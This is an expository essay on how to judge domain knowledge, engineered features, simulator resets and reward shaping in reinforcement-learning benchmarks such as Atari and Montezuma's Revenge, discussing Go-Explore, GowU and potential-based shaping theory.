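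A strict reader could disqualify all these systems, yet a program that relies far more on hard-coded knowledge could pass. A program with 57 hand-written scripts, one for each of 57 Atari games, could recognise the title screen and run the matching script. It would work unchanged on all 57 games without having learned anything.

Machado and colleagues recommend a version of the test that is harder to defeat. Developers choose their settings on a few training games, then freeze them before trying the rest of the 60 or so. The script program would fail this test if it had scripts only for the training games. Researchers have applied the rule inconsistently, with some choosing settings using the whole collection and others tuning them separately for each game.

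The loss-of-life signal passes the same-settings test, because an agent can use it in every game with the same line of code. But Machado and colleagues advise against it, partly to minimize game-specific information. Someone had to find where each game stores its count of lives so that the software connecting agents to the games could supply it. However, the same software also reads each game's score from memory, and almost every agent learns from the score. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) lists three common set-ups, all of which clip rewards but only one of which ends episodes when a life is lost.

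### Why somebody put it in

The source test comes closest to what most people probably mean by "domain knowledge". It separates two uses of action repeat that look almost identical in the code. DeepMind repeated actions for four frames in most games for a general reason, to save computation, but for three in Space Invaders because it knew that the blinking lasers were invisible to an agent that saw only every fourth frame.

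Reward clipping is harder to classify. Mnih and colleagues introduced it because the scale of scores "varies greatly from game to game". That is knowledge about Atari games as a group, not about how to play any of them. Whether it counts as domain knowledge depends on whether "this task" means one game or the whole collection.

Parts of a single item can also get different results on this test. The idea of convolution passes because it didn't come from Go, but Marcus points out that DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero's convolutional layers parameters suited to Go, and some of those may not pass.

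Automated search is the clearest counterexample. Suppose a developer who knows nothing about the corridor game has a program try a thousand reward bonuses and keep the one that works best, which turns out to be a bonus for touching the key. Nobody added it because they knew that keys matter, but the finished agent has the same hint as one whose designer did know. Tuning a discount factor by trial and error on one game is a milder case.

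Applying the source test strictly would lead to the opposite mistake of counting Monte Carlo tree search as domain knowledge in a Go program simply because it came from Go research.

People also forget why a setting was chosen. Hessel and colleagues note that researchers often copy settings that worked in earlier papers on the same games, without knowing how much tuning went into them. A developer can then honestly call a number "standard" even though someone else fitted it to those games years before.

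### Swapping hand-set parts for adaptive ones

Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much the usual Atari heuristics contribute. They built an agent that replaced four hand-set parts with ones that adapt during training. They then changed one part at a time, either restoring the usual heuristic or, in three cases, removing the part without replacing it. They trained each agent on 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game, and compared the agents' median scores across games, measured relative to human performance.

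| Hand-set part | Adaptive part | Adaptive against hand-set | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | PopArt, which rescales learning by the running average and spread of returns | Clipping clearly better overall | Very poor |
| Fixed discount factor | Training adjusts γ | Adaptive slightly better | Very poor |
| Each action repeated four times | Agent chooses how long to repeat, up to six times | Nearly equal | Competitive for 100 million frames, then levelled off |
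| Small, grey, stacked frames | Full-colour screen and a network with memory | Adaptive better | Not tried |

Three of the four heuristics were therefore unnecessary on the games people had designed them for, and the exception was clipping. The team suggests that clipping does more than even out the scores, because an agent with clipped rewards tries to score often rather than score a lot, which is a good way to play many Atari games. It works less well in a few, such as Centipede, where the agent with clipping got stuck in a poor strategy and PopArt did much better.

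The best discount factor, γ, differed between tasks. In a toy chain of nine squares, fixed values between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. An adaptive agent started at 0.95, which had done badly as a fixed value, then lowered it and matched the best fixed setting. On Atari, the adaptive agent learned to look almost 1,000 steps or more ahead (a γ of about 0.999) in games such as Bank Heist, but shortened its horizon during training in Surround. A value tuned on one of these games therefore contains some information about that game, even though it is a single number that the agent could use in any task.

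Next, the team trained the fully adaptive agent and one with all the usual heuristics on 28 control tasks, without retuning either. They removed convolution and changed the output from button presses to the continuous movements these tasks need, but changed nothing else. The adaptive agent did much better on average. In aggregate, it also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for those tasks.

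This is good evidence that the Atari heuristics, taken together, were partly specific to Atari. It doesn't show which of them hurt performance, because the comparison was of whole agents. Clipping probably wasn't the cause, since the rewards on the control tasks already lay between 0 and 1. The adaptive agent also depended on its designers' choices. They picked its learning rate from three candidates on Atari, and PopArt and the adjustable discount each have their own step size.

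The removal test is a flawed definition of domain knowledge because it measures importance, and general parts of a system can also be important. For example, performance drops to chance if developers remove the learning algorithm, which may be the most general part of the system.

The removal test can also miss domain knowledge. Machado and colleagues cite earlier work in which ending episodes on a lost life hurt performance. The loss-of-life signal would then not count as domain knowledge under the test, although it is the item on the list that experts most clearly regard as game-specific. Surely a game-specific hint is still domain knowledge even if it hurts performance.

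Results also vary with the rest of the system. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) found that clipping had no significant effect in Atari games with several agents, while repeating actions for four frames helped a lot. An item can also matter early in training but not later. AlphaZero succeeded at Go without using board symmetries, but it also had more training, so its success doesn't show how much the symmetries matter.

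### Counting the information

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can make a system skilled at a known task by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A high score therefore shows little about the system's ability to learn. Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience.

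Chollet uses the term system-centric generalization for a program's ability to handle situations it has never met. A program can have this ability even if an engineer studied a set of IQ puzzles, worked out the pattern and wrote fixed rules that solve new puzzles of the same type. Developer-aware generalization requires the situation to be new to the developer as well. The program with 57 scripts has none, because its developers had studied every game. Running one agent on many games doesn't demonstrate developer-aware generalization either if the developers know in advance which games they will be.

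The formula for priors uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and let I be the system before training. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | I) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when it has I to draw on. The system's priors about the task are

P = (H(S) − H(S | I)) / H(S)

If the untrained system already contains the whole solution, H(S | I) is close to zero and P is close to 1. If nothing in the system helps, P is 0. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly affects P, so a system containing a large encyclopedia of birds has almost no priors about chess.

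Experience, E, counts how much new and relevant information the system receives at each training step, again as a fraction of H(S). Leaving out the weights for different tasks, the measure of intelligence is the average of

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the designer's system and the simplest program for the training situations together leave unexplained. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equal difficulty, one with P = 0.8 and E = 0.1, the other with P = 0.1 and E = 0.3. The second scores 2.25 times as high, because P + E is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

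Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly because, as Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence*, Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and no computable function approximates it to within a fixed error. The ratios also depend on the programming language. In Gurevich's example, a generalization difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, in a language where every program is a million units longer. The same change would cut P from 99% to about 0.01%. One could agree on a single language with little built into it, but the lengths would still be uncomputable.

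A rougher measure of a hint is the number of bits of information it supplies. In the five-square corridor, one of 64 six-move sequences wins, so finding it takes 6 bits. A hint that gives the two moves to the key leaves 16 sequences, or 4 bits, so it supplies 2 bits, a third of the total. In the 21-square corridor, the hint supplies 10 of 30 bits, also a third. Hints that supply the same share of the solution can still affect learning very differently. This one raises a random player's chance of winning from 1 in 64 to 1 in 16 in the short corridor, but from about one in a billion to about one in a million in the long one.

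*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) uses a similar count. It takes all the hypotheses that fit the training data, finds the fraction that also work on new data, and uses the negative logarithm of that fraction as the amount of inductive bias the task requires. With the three levers, two wirings fit the results from A and B, and one of them predicts C correctly, so the learner needs one bit. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) estimates such quantities for real models by sampling random hypotheses and modelling how badly they do. It can compare network designs, so it might work as a test for convolution. But its result depends on the set of hypotheses, and it measures how much inductive bias a task requires, not how much an item such as reward clipping contributes.

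Even a perfect length test would not separate domain knowledge from general design. If the best program for a game includes a routine for tracking moving objects, a system with that routine built in has substantial priors about that game and hundreds of others. Convolution would count against an Atari agent for the same reason, and the test would need a comparison across tasks to show that convolution is general. A discount factor can carry only a few digits of information, so it would hardly count even if a developer had tuned it on the game the question asks about.

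Chollet counts knowledge about the outside world against a system, but not assumptions about how to learn, which he treats as part of the intelligence he wants to measure. He concedes that the boundary is subjective, and says the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could fall on either side.

He also accepts that fully quantifying priors is impractical, and recommends that test designers list them and compare only systems with similar priors. His own test, ARC, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles and the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. He lists the priors it relies on, which are basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry. He also keeps 200 of its 1,000 tasks private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

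### What a resolver can check

The same-settings test is the easiest to apply from a published paper. A resolver can look for settings that change from game to game, which good papers disclose. *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, for example, states that its agents effectively repeat actions for 16 frames instead of the usual 4 in every Atari run it reports. But Machado and colleagues found that papers report action repeat inconsistently, and a table of final settings doesn't show which games the developers used to choose those settings. To find that out, a resolver needs a statement from the authors or records of their experiments.

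A resolver can also apply the replacement test from a paper if the developers have listed what they would have to change, or have moved the system to a second task and described the changes. Otherwise the resolver needs the code and enough expertise to judge it.

To apply the source test, a resolver has to rely on the developers' own explanations. Papers explain some choices, such as clipping, but rarely all of them. Developers who want a result to count also have an incentive to describe a helpful choice as routine.

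The removal test requires a published experiment or the means to run one. A training run usually takes 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play, and a study as large as Hessel and colleagues' requires 456 runs for each version of the agent. A resolver with the code and a large budget could run such a study. No resolver can carry out the exact length test, even with full access, and estimating the length requires the model, the data and an agreed set of alternatives.

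## Engineered features and simulator access in Montezuma's Revenge

Published scores on Montezuma's Revenge range from 0 to more than 40 million. Engineered features and reset access account for much of the difference. Engineered features are inputs that people chose and computed for a system because they knew the inputs mattered for the task. Reset access is the ability to return a simulator to an earlier saved state during training.

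### Why random play fails

The player guides an explorer through connected rooms with ladders, ropes, skulls and laser beams, collecting keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms, though a player can finish it without visiting all of them. Each level ends in a treasure room, and the levels after the third are nearly identical to the third.

The emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console, accepts 18 joystick actions, and a player can need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) report in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that ordinary reinforcement learning usually fails to leave the first room and scores 400 points or less. More training helps only a little. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) list standard algorithms in *Go-Explore* that scored 2,500 or less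 after playing for up to 22 billion frames, which is more than eleven years of continuous play.

Researchers had therefore begun to give agents a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, an approach called intrinsic motivation. By late 2018, the best such system averaged 11,347 points and finished the first level in one of ten runs.

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two causes of this slow progress. The first, which they call detachment, is that an agent may explore half of one area, wander into another, and forget the way back to the first area, where it has already used up the bonuses along the route. The second, derailment, is that the random actions agents take to explore often keep them from returning to the edge of what they have explored. If 5% of an agent's actions are random, it has only about a 0.6% chance of repeating a path of 100 exact actions.

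### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore, which the ride-hailing company Uber's AI laboratory announced in November 2018, avoids both problems by saving its place. Its exploration phase doesn't use a neural network. The program keeps an archive of game states, grouped into "cells" of similar states, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
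2. Return to that cell by loading the saved state of the emulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Save a state for every new cell. If a cell is already in the archive, replace its saved state when the new route scored more, or scored the same in fewer steps.

This would help a great deal in the 21-square corridor, where a random player finds the shortest win about once in a billion attempts. Suppose a program saves every combination of square and key that it reaches, picks one at random, and takes one random step from it. There are at most 40 such states before a win, so the program picks the most advanced one at least one time in 40, and then moves the right way half the time. Each of the 30 moves therefore takes at most 80 tries on average, so a win takes at most 2,400 steps on average.

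Exploration produces a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly as it did before. A second phase, called robustification, trains a neural network that can handle unexpected changes in the game. Ecoffet and colleagues used the "backward algorithm", which starts the network near the end of a successful path and trains it until it scores as much as the path did from there. The starting point then moves back in small steps until it reaches the beginning of the game. This phase also relies on loading saved states.

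Robustification took over 4 billion frames, compared with 1.2 billion for exploration. It succeeded in 40% of attempts when the network learned from a single path, and in all five attempts when it learned from ten.

### Two ways to define a cell

The definition of a cell determines which situations the program treats as new. Ecoffet and colleagues tried two definitions.

One cell representation shrinks the screen to 11 × 8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness, and groups all screens that look the same at that size into one cell. The other uses engineered features: the explorer's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, and the rooms where the explorer found the keys it now holds. The team wrote small programs to recognise the explorer and other objects on the screen, and combined their output with its knowledge of the game's map. The team also made the program more likely to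 choose cells in the highest level reached so far.

In the corridor, including the key in the cell makes a great difference. If cells recorded only the square, "square 2 with the key" and "square 2 without it" would be the same cell. The program already has a shorter route to square 2 with the same score of zero, so it would discard the state with the key. It would then have to get from the key to the door in a single burst of random moves.

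These features are domain knowledge by the source test, because the team picked them knowing that keys and levels matter in this game. They also are by the replacement test, because for Pitfall!, another Atari game with sparse rewards, the team had to write new code for recognising rooms and used only the position and the room.

The features determined which paths the final network learned from, even though the network itself sees only the screen. I therefore don't think a resolver should accept a developer's claim that the trained model has no domain knowledge.

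The shrunken screen is much more general, but the team found its dimensions by trying many combinations. With the same settings, Go-Explore found no reward in Pitfall!. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) replaced the fixed dimensions with a procedure that chooses new ones during each run to spread recent screens evenly over a suitable number of cells. The team tuned this procedure on Montezuma's Revenge and checked it on one other game, Gravitar. Exploration then found paths that scored above the human average in all 55 Atari games tested, which is good evidence that little of the procedure is specific to Montezuma's Revenge.

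### What each score measures

The averages below come from three rounds of publication. Each exploration score comes from a single path that worked in a fully predictable game. Final scores are averages over many games played by the trained networks, under one of two kinds of randomness. With random starts, the player does nothing for up to 30 steps at the beginning. With sticky actions, the game may repeat the previous action at any step instead of carrying out the new one.

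| Version | Exploration | Final, random starts only | Final, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screen, 2018 | – | 35,410 | 33,836 |
| Features, 2018 | – | 469,209 | 281,264 |
| Shrunken screen, 2019 | 57,439 | – | 43,763 |
| Features, 2019 | 148,220 | – | 666,474 |
| Shrunken screen, 2021 | 24,758 | – | 43,791 |
| Features, 2021 | – | – | 1,731,645 |

The last figure comes from the 2020 preprint of the *Nature* paper, *First return then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues). The published version gives "over 1.7 million".

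Exploration scores can be higher or lower than final ones. The exploration score of 57,439 was raised by a bug in the game. In the treasure room, a certain sequence of actions stops the game from moving the player to the next level, and gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of the 57 runs that finished the first level in 2019, 51 had a best path that exploited the bug. The team filtered out such paths before training the networks, so even the version "without domain knowledge" involved some knowledge of this game.

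With the engineered features, the final scores were higher than the exploration scores. The team cut the paths off at the end of level 3, but the networks trained on them cleared 49.7 levels on average because the later levels are so similar.

The maximum near 18 million comes from a single game. Test games normally stop after 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Without that limit, the best network in 2019 scored 18,003,200, against a human record of 1,219,200, and cleared 1,441 levels in 28.7 hours. Its score was 27 times the average of 666,474 in the same paper. The 2020 preprint describes an agent that often scored over 40 million without the limit.

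### The dispute of 2018

Before releasing a paper, Uber announced in a blog post that it had "solved" the game. Irpan responded in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* with several objections, some much more serious than others.

The headline score of over 2 million depended on the engineered features, while the version without them averaged about 35,000. Irpan thought this was a minor presentation issue, since the post reported both scores.

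Irpan also objected that Uber had tested its networks only with random starts but compared them with a system tested with sticky actions. Lehman and colleagues replied a week after the announcement that they hadn't known of the shift to the harder test. They tested the existing networks with sticky actions, without retraining them. The average score fell by 45% to 19,540 for the version without engineered features, and by 85% to 72,543 for the version with them. Nine days later they published results for networks trained with sticky actions, which scored 33,836 without the features and 281,264 with them. Irpan was right about the test, but all four scores beat the previous record, so the ranking didn't change.

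Irpan cared much more about how the system had trained. Exploration required either loading saved states or replaying actions in a game with no randomness, and the backward algorithm also needed saved states. In earlier work on simulated robots, starting from a wider range of states had helped more than almost any change of algorithm. Irpan therefore wanted "a large asterisk" on any comparison with systems that always start from the beginning.

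A predictable game can also reward the wrong plan. In Irpan's example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny one is the better target. If the archer first learns to aim at it and then has to shoot in strong wind, the plan requires an impossible shot.

Lehman and colleagues answered that developers already train most robots in simulators, which they can make predictable and resettable. They saw no reason to care whether every stage of training included randomness, as long as the final policy could cope with it. They proposed separate benchmarks for systems that face randomness only in testing and systems that also face it in training. They conceded that they had no result on the stricter version, where the earlier record still stood. In the 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues described a problem much like the archer's, in which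 a robot trained in a predictable simulator learns to run across a busy highway instead of taking the bridge.

I think both sides were right about different benchmarks. Irpan distinguished tasks such as chess, which people want solved by any means, from toy problems, where researchers withhold information to see what an algorithm can do without it. Irpan put Montezuma's Revenge closer to the toy problems. Nobody needs a machine that plays this game, so a score on it, together with the training conditions, is mainly useful as evidence about the method.

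An experiment in the *Nature* paper partly settled the matter. In policy-based Go-Explore, a network learns to return to a chosen cell by playing its way there, with sticky actions throughout training. This version averaged 97,728 points. Irpan had written that a solution with sticky actions at every stage and no control over the starting state would be worth attention. Policy-based Go-Explore meets both conditions, but it used the engineered features.

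| | Loads saved states | Plays its way back |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screen | 43,791 | Not reported |
| Features | 1,731,645 | 97,728 |

Removing the features from the version with both kinds of help lowers the score by a factor of about 40, and removing resets lowers it by a factor of about 18. These ratios are rough because the versions also differ in other ways, including cell size. The score of 97,728 also appears to come from the best path found during training, rather than a test average.

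Neither engineered features nor simulator access is enough without a good algorithm. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a system with the same features that explored by intrinsic motivation and scored 12,240. A standard form of Monte Carlo tree search scored 0 even when it could plan inside the emulator, the same score as MuZero.

### Is reset access knowledge of the game?

The same command saves and loads states in every Atari game, so a developer can use it without having seen Montezuma's Revenge. Reset access therefore isn't domain knowledge by the source test. It also passes the replacement test as long as the other tasks are simulated games, but it would fail if they included a physical robot, which can't be returned exactly to an earlier state.

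Every Atari agent trains on an emulator that can load saved states, but most agents never use this feature. It helps only when the learner is allowed to load states, which gives it a kind of practice that a person at the console doesn't get. The load command contains no information about where the keys are, yet in the corridor it replaced a billion attempts with a few thousand steps.

I would therefore treat it as a third kind of help, privileged access to the environment. Excluding only "domain knowledge" would still allow it, but requiring a system to learn under the same conditions as a human player would rule it out, even if the clause's author never thought about resets.

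Whether a reset gives an agent human knowledge of the solution depends largely on who chooses the state. Irpan compared resets to starting positions designed by people, and the comparison holds when a designer starts the corridor agent with the key already in hand, because that state provides information about the solution. Go-Explore, however, can return only to states it has already reached through its own play. Its designers gave it the ability to return, but it had to find the useful states itself. The backward algorithm differs in the same way, since its inventors had applied it to a recording of a person playing Montezuma's Revenge. Its starting points therefore came from human data, whereas Go-Explore's came from its own exploration.

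DeepMind listed the rules inside AlphaGo Zero's simulator as domain knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero also needed the simulator to play. Go-Explore's final network plays without one, so its ability to reset the simulator during training affects only claims about how it learned.

### GowU and its claim to use no domain knowledge

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, used no cells. Their program, GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge "without relying on domain-specific knowledge". They compare this with 43,791 for the shrunken-screen version of Go-Explore.

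GowU explores with 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. Each copy repeats one random action for 5 to 15 steps, with occasional deviations. In each group, the program then finds the surviving copy with the highest score and loads its state into every copy that has lost a life. If several copies tie, as often happens when rewards are sparse, it chooses the one with the least familiar screen.

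Familiarity is measured with two neural networks. One has random, fixed weights, and the other learns to imitate its outputs on the screens seen so far. A screen is probably new if the imitation is poor. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed this measure and picked survivors at random, the search never finished the first level, even though it could still use resets.

Every 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the leader's state. If all the copies in a group die, the program sends each one back to an earlier point on its own route. Mhammedi and Cohan then train a network on the best paths with a modified backward algorithm.

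GowU used sticky actions in both phases, so it depends on resets but not on a predictable game. Go-Explore explored without sticky actions, which puts GowU at a disadvantage in this respect. The paths averaged 98,249 points over 100 exploration runs, and the final networks' averages ranged from 130,501 to 263,111 over ten training runs. Go-Explore with engineered features still scored almost nine times as much as GowU's average.

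GowU uses several kinds of help, all of which Mhammedi and Cohan disclose. As before, "yes" means the item counts as domain knowledge when the other tasks are Atari games.

| Item | Source test | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|
| Loading saved states | No | No |
| Losing a life counts as failure | Yes | No |
| Failure state that blocks a bug in Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | No |
| Extra input in Montezuma's Revenge: the screen at the last reward | Yes | No |
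| Losing points counts as failure in Pitfall! | Yes | Yes |
| Timer disabled in Pitfall! during exploration | Yes | Yes |
| Length of random runs, chosen per game | Unclear | Unclear |

The loss-of-life signal gets the same results here as it did for DQN, but GowU uses it for a more important decision, which copies to abandon. In the *Nature* paper's main experiments, an episode continued until the player had lost every life. GowU therefore had a signal that Go-Explore lacked, which may explain part of GowU's advantage.

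The failure state for the bug is the most serious problem for the claim. In a room with a rolling skull, an explorer carrying a key who jumps off a rope onto the skull's platform loses the key and gains points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the program could repeat this forever and never leave the level. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that runs whenever the score rises. It compares a 20 × 20 pixel patch with stored pictures of the room, then checks the area around the rope for sudden movement. If both checks succeed, the program treats that copy as dead.

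This detector is hand-written code that recognises a particular action in a particular room, much like the code behind Go-Explore's engineered features. It is plainly domain knowledge under the source test, but the replacement test fails to identify it as such because the detector could stay in the program for other games, where it would almost certainly do nothing.

The detector gives GowU valuable help by keeping the search from getting stuck, though it doesn't provide a strategy for playing well. Without it, an endless supply of points might even have raised the exploration score. The detector also required Mhammedi and Cohan to decide what counts as cheating. Some of GowU's best networks learned to walk back and forth near the first room until its key reappears, which can finish a level faster. Mhammedi and Cohan allowed this as a feature of the game, and they note that some levels can't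 be finished without it. They did not allow the treasure-room trick, and discarded any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

The extra input, which is easier to overlook, is the screen from the moment of the last reward. The network receives it along with the four most recent screens, and it helps the network distinguish between visits to the same room. It was added because players return to rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, but it could be used unchanged in any other game.

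Pitfall! ends after twenty minutes. To let exploration continue, Mhammedi and Cohan held the clock at 19:59 by writing to two bytes of the console's memory, using tables of the game's unusual codes for minutes and seconds. They switched the timer back on for training the network and for testing. Holding the clock doesn't show the program where the treasure is, so its effect resembles that of reset access. Unlike a reset, it requires detailed knowledge of one game, and writing to the same bytes in another game could corrupt that game. The program would also have to stop treating lost points as failure in a game such as Skiing, where every score is negative.

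The two items for Pitfall! affect only that game's score of 101,972. For Montezuma's Revenge, the claim to use no domain-specific knowledge passes the replacement test but fails the source test, mainly because of the bug detector. A run without the detector would show how much the score of 196,312 depends on it. Mhammedi and Cohan ran such comparisons for the familiarity measure, the regrouping and the number of groups, but report none for the detector.

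## What reward shaping is and when it changes the task

Go-Explore and GowU cope with the sparse rewards of Montezuma's Revenge by returning to promising states. Reward shaping instead makes rewards less sparse by adding rewards for intermediate steps, so that a task becomes easier to learn. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes R for the task's own reward and F for the added one. The agent trains on R + F, but researchers still judge it by R alone.

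In Montezuma's Revenge, a designer's bonus for walking towards a key would be shaping, because it doesn't count towards the score that a forecasting question is about. The points that the game itself awards along the way do count, so they are not shaping. DQN's reward clipping replaces R instead of adding to it, so it falls outside this definition, although it can also change which policy is best.

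Curiosity bonuses, such as those in the intrinsic-motivation systems that preceded Go-Explore, are harder to separate from shaping. Bahrpeyma counts them as shaping when a system adds them to the task reward. But in a hand-designed shaping reward, a person decides which states get a bonus, whereas the system calculates curiosity bonuses from its own experience, such as how often it has visited a room. An unfamiliar dead end therefore gets the same bonus as an unfamiliar stretch of the right path.

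A curriculum gives the agent easier tasks first without changing the rewards. The backward algorithm in Go-Explore is one example, because it starts training near the end of a successful path.

### A corridor with one reward

Take a corridor of squares numbered 0 to n, this time without a key. The agent starts on square 0, where it can only move forward. On every later square it can move forward or back. It earns 1 for reaching square n and nothing before that.

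Suppose that the agent moves at random until its first win. Let E(k) be the average number of steps it needs from square k. Then E(n) = 0, and

E(0) = 1 + E(1)

E(k) = 1 + ½E(k − 1) + ½E(k + 1) for the squares in between

The solution is E(k) = n² − k², so the walk from the start takes n² steps on average. That is 400 steps for n = 20 and 40,000 for n = 200. (The 21-square corridor with a key was much harder because its episodes stopped after 30 moves, which left no room for a single wrong step.)

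The designer can now add a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step away. The forced first step earns 1, so an agent that repeats the last action that earned a positive reward will go straight to the goal, in 20 steps when n = 20. An agent that learns about each square separately will choose the wrong direction first on about half of the 19 squares where it has a choice. Each mistake adds two steps, so this agent needs 39 steps on average the first time.

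Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 analysis by Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong that explains this kind of saving in terms of the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. In the corridor, the added reward shortens the horizon from as many as 20 decisions to one. But the designer had to know where the goal was in order to write that reward.

### A bonus that changes the best policy

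The penalty for stepping back is essential. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

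*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with an agent moving across a few squares. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together gain 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the agent loses 2 points on the round trip, the same as before the designer changed the rewards.

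Whether a one-sided bonus changes the best policy also depends on its size. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, suppose each forward step earns a bonus of 0.1 and stepping back has no penalty. On the last square before the goal, the agent can finish for 1.1 points or step back and forth forever for about 4.97, so the best policy is never to finish. With a bonus of 0.01, finishing is worth 1.01 and going back and forth only about 0.50, so the best policy is still to head for the goal.

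### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged however large the added rewards are. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. An action a that takes the agent from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Apart from the discount, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. In the corridor, Φ could be minus the number of squares left to the goal. With γ = 1, the agent then gets 1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, the same rewards as before.

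To see why the best policy doesn't change, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next one, and the same happens to every later potential except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is

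γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer can remove this term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent cannot change it. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. The proof also holds when outcomes are partly random, because the terms cancel along every possible path.

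Bahrpeyma points out that an agent can earn some shaping reward by going round in a loop. In the 20-step corridor with γ = 0.99, stepping from square 0 to square 1 and back earns 0.398. But the loop delays all later shaping rewards by two steps, which reduces their value from 20 to 19.602. The total is still 20, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

### Final states

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two moves that both end the episode:

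| Final state | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The starting state has a potential of 0. The agent should choose g₂, but the shaped reward is higher for g₁ whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. If the designer sets both final potentials to zero, the shaped rewards are 0 and 100 again.

The same condition applies when a training program stops an episode after a fixed number of moves. The state where it stops must have a potential of zero in that episode, even if that state keeps its usual potential in other episodes where the agent passes through it.

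Correct shaping can look odd because the goal's potential has to be zero. Suppose the corridor's potential is the number of squares the agent has covered, instead of minus the number left. With γ = 1, the agent gains 1 point for each forward step until the last, when it loses all 19 points it has collected. A list of bonuses that an agent keeps is therefore usually not potential-based.

### In what sense the form is necessary

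Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. If an added reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and can't be written as a discounted difference of potentials, then it changes the best policy in some environment.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless. The one-sided bonus of 0.01 in the corridor, for example, didn't change the best policy. If the goal had been worth 0.2 instead of 1, the same bonus would have kept the agent stepping back and forth. A designer who knows the environment well enough can use such a bonus safely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

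Knowing part of how the environment works usually doesn't make other kinds of shaping safe. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) considered a designer who knows only that certain moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall. They proved that potential-based shaping is still the only safe kind in discounted tasks that never end. The proof requires that, whenever the agent could move from a state to either of two next states, the designer can't rule out that different actions lead to them. They compare the potential to height on a hill, where the energy needed for a climb depends on the heights at the two ends and not on the path.

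The result covers only rewards that depend on a single move. Bahrpeyma describes methods that allow a wider range of rewards by keeping track of earlier rewards or using the agent's own value estimates. One of them, published by Grant Forbes and colleagues in 2025, corrects curiosity bonuses so that they don't change the best policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, it kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploring without a bonus.

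### Shaping as a set of starting values

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the goal, but the potential can still contain a lot of information about how to reach it. Wiewiora (2003) formalized this for Q-learning, which DQN implements with a neural network, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the future reward from taking that action. When an action takes the agent from s to s′ and earns r, the program calculates an error,

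r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. It then adds a fraction of this error to Q(s, a).

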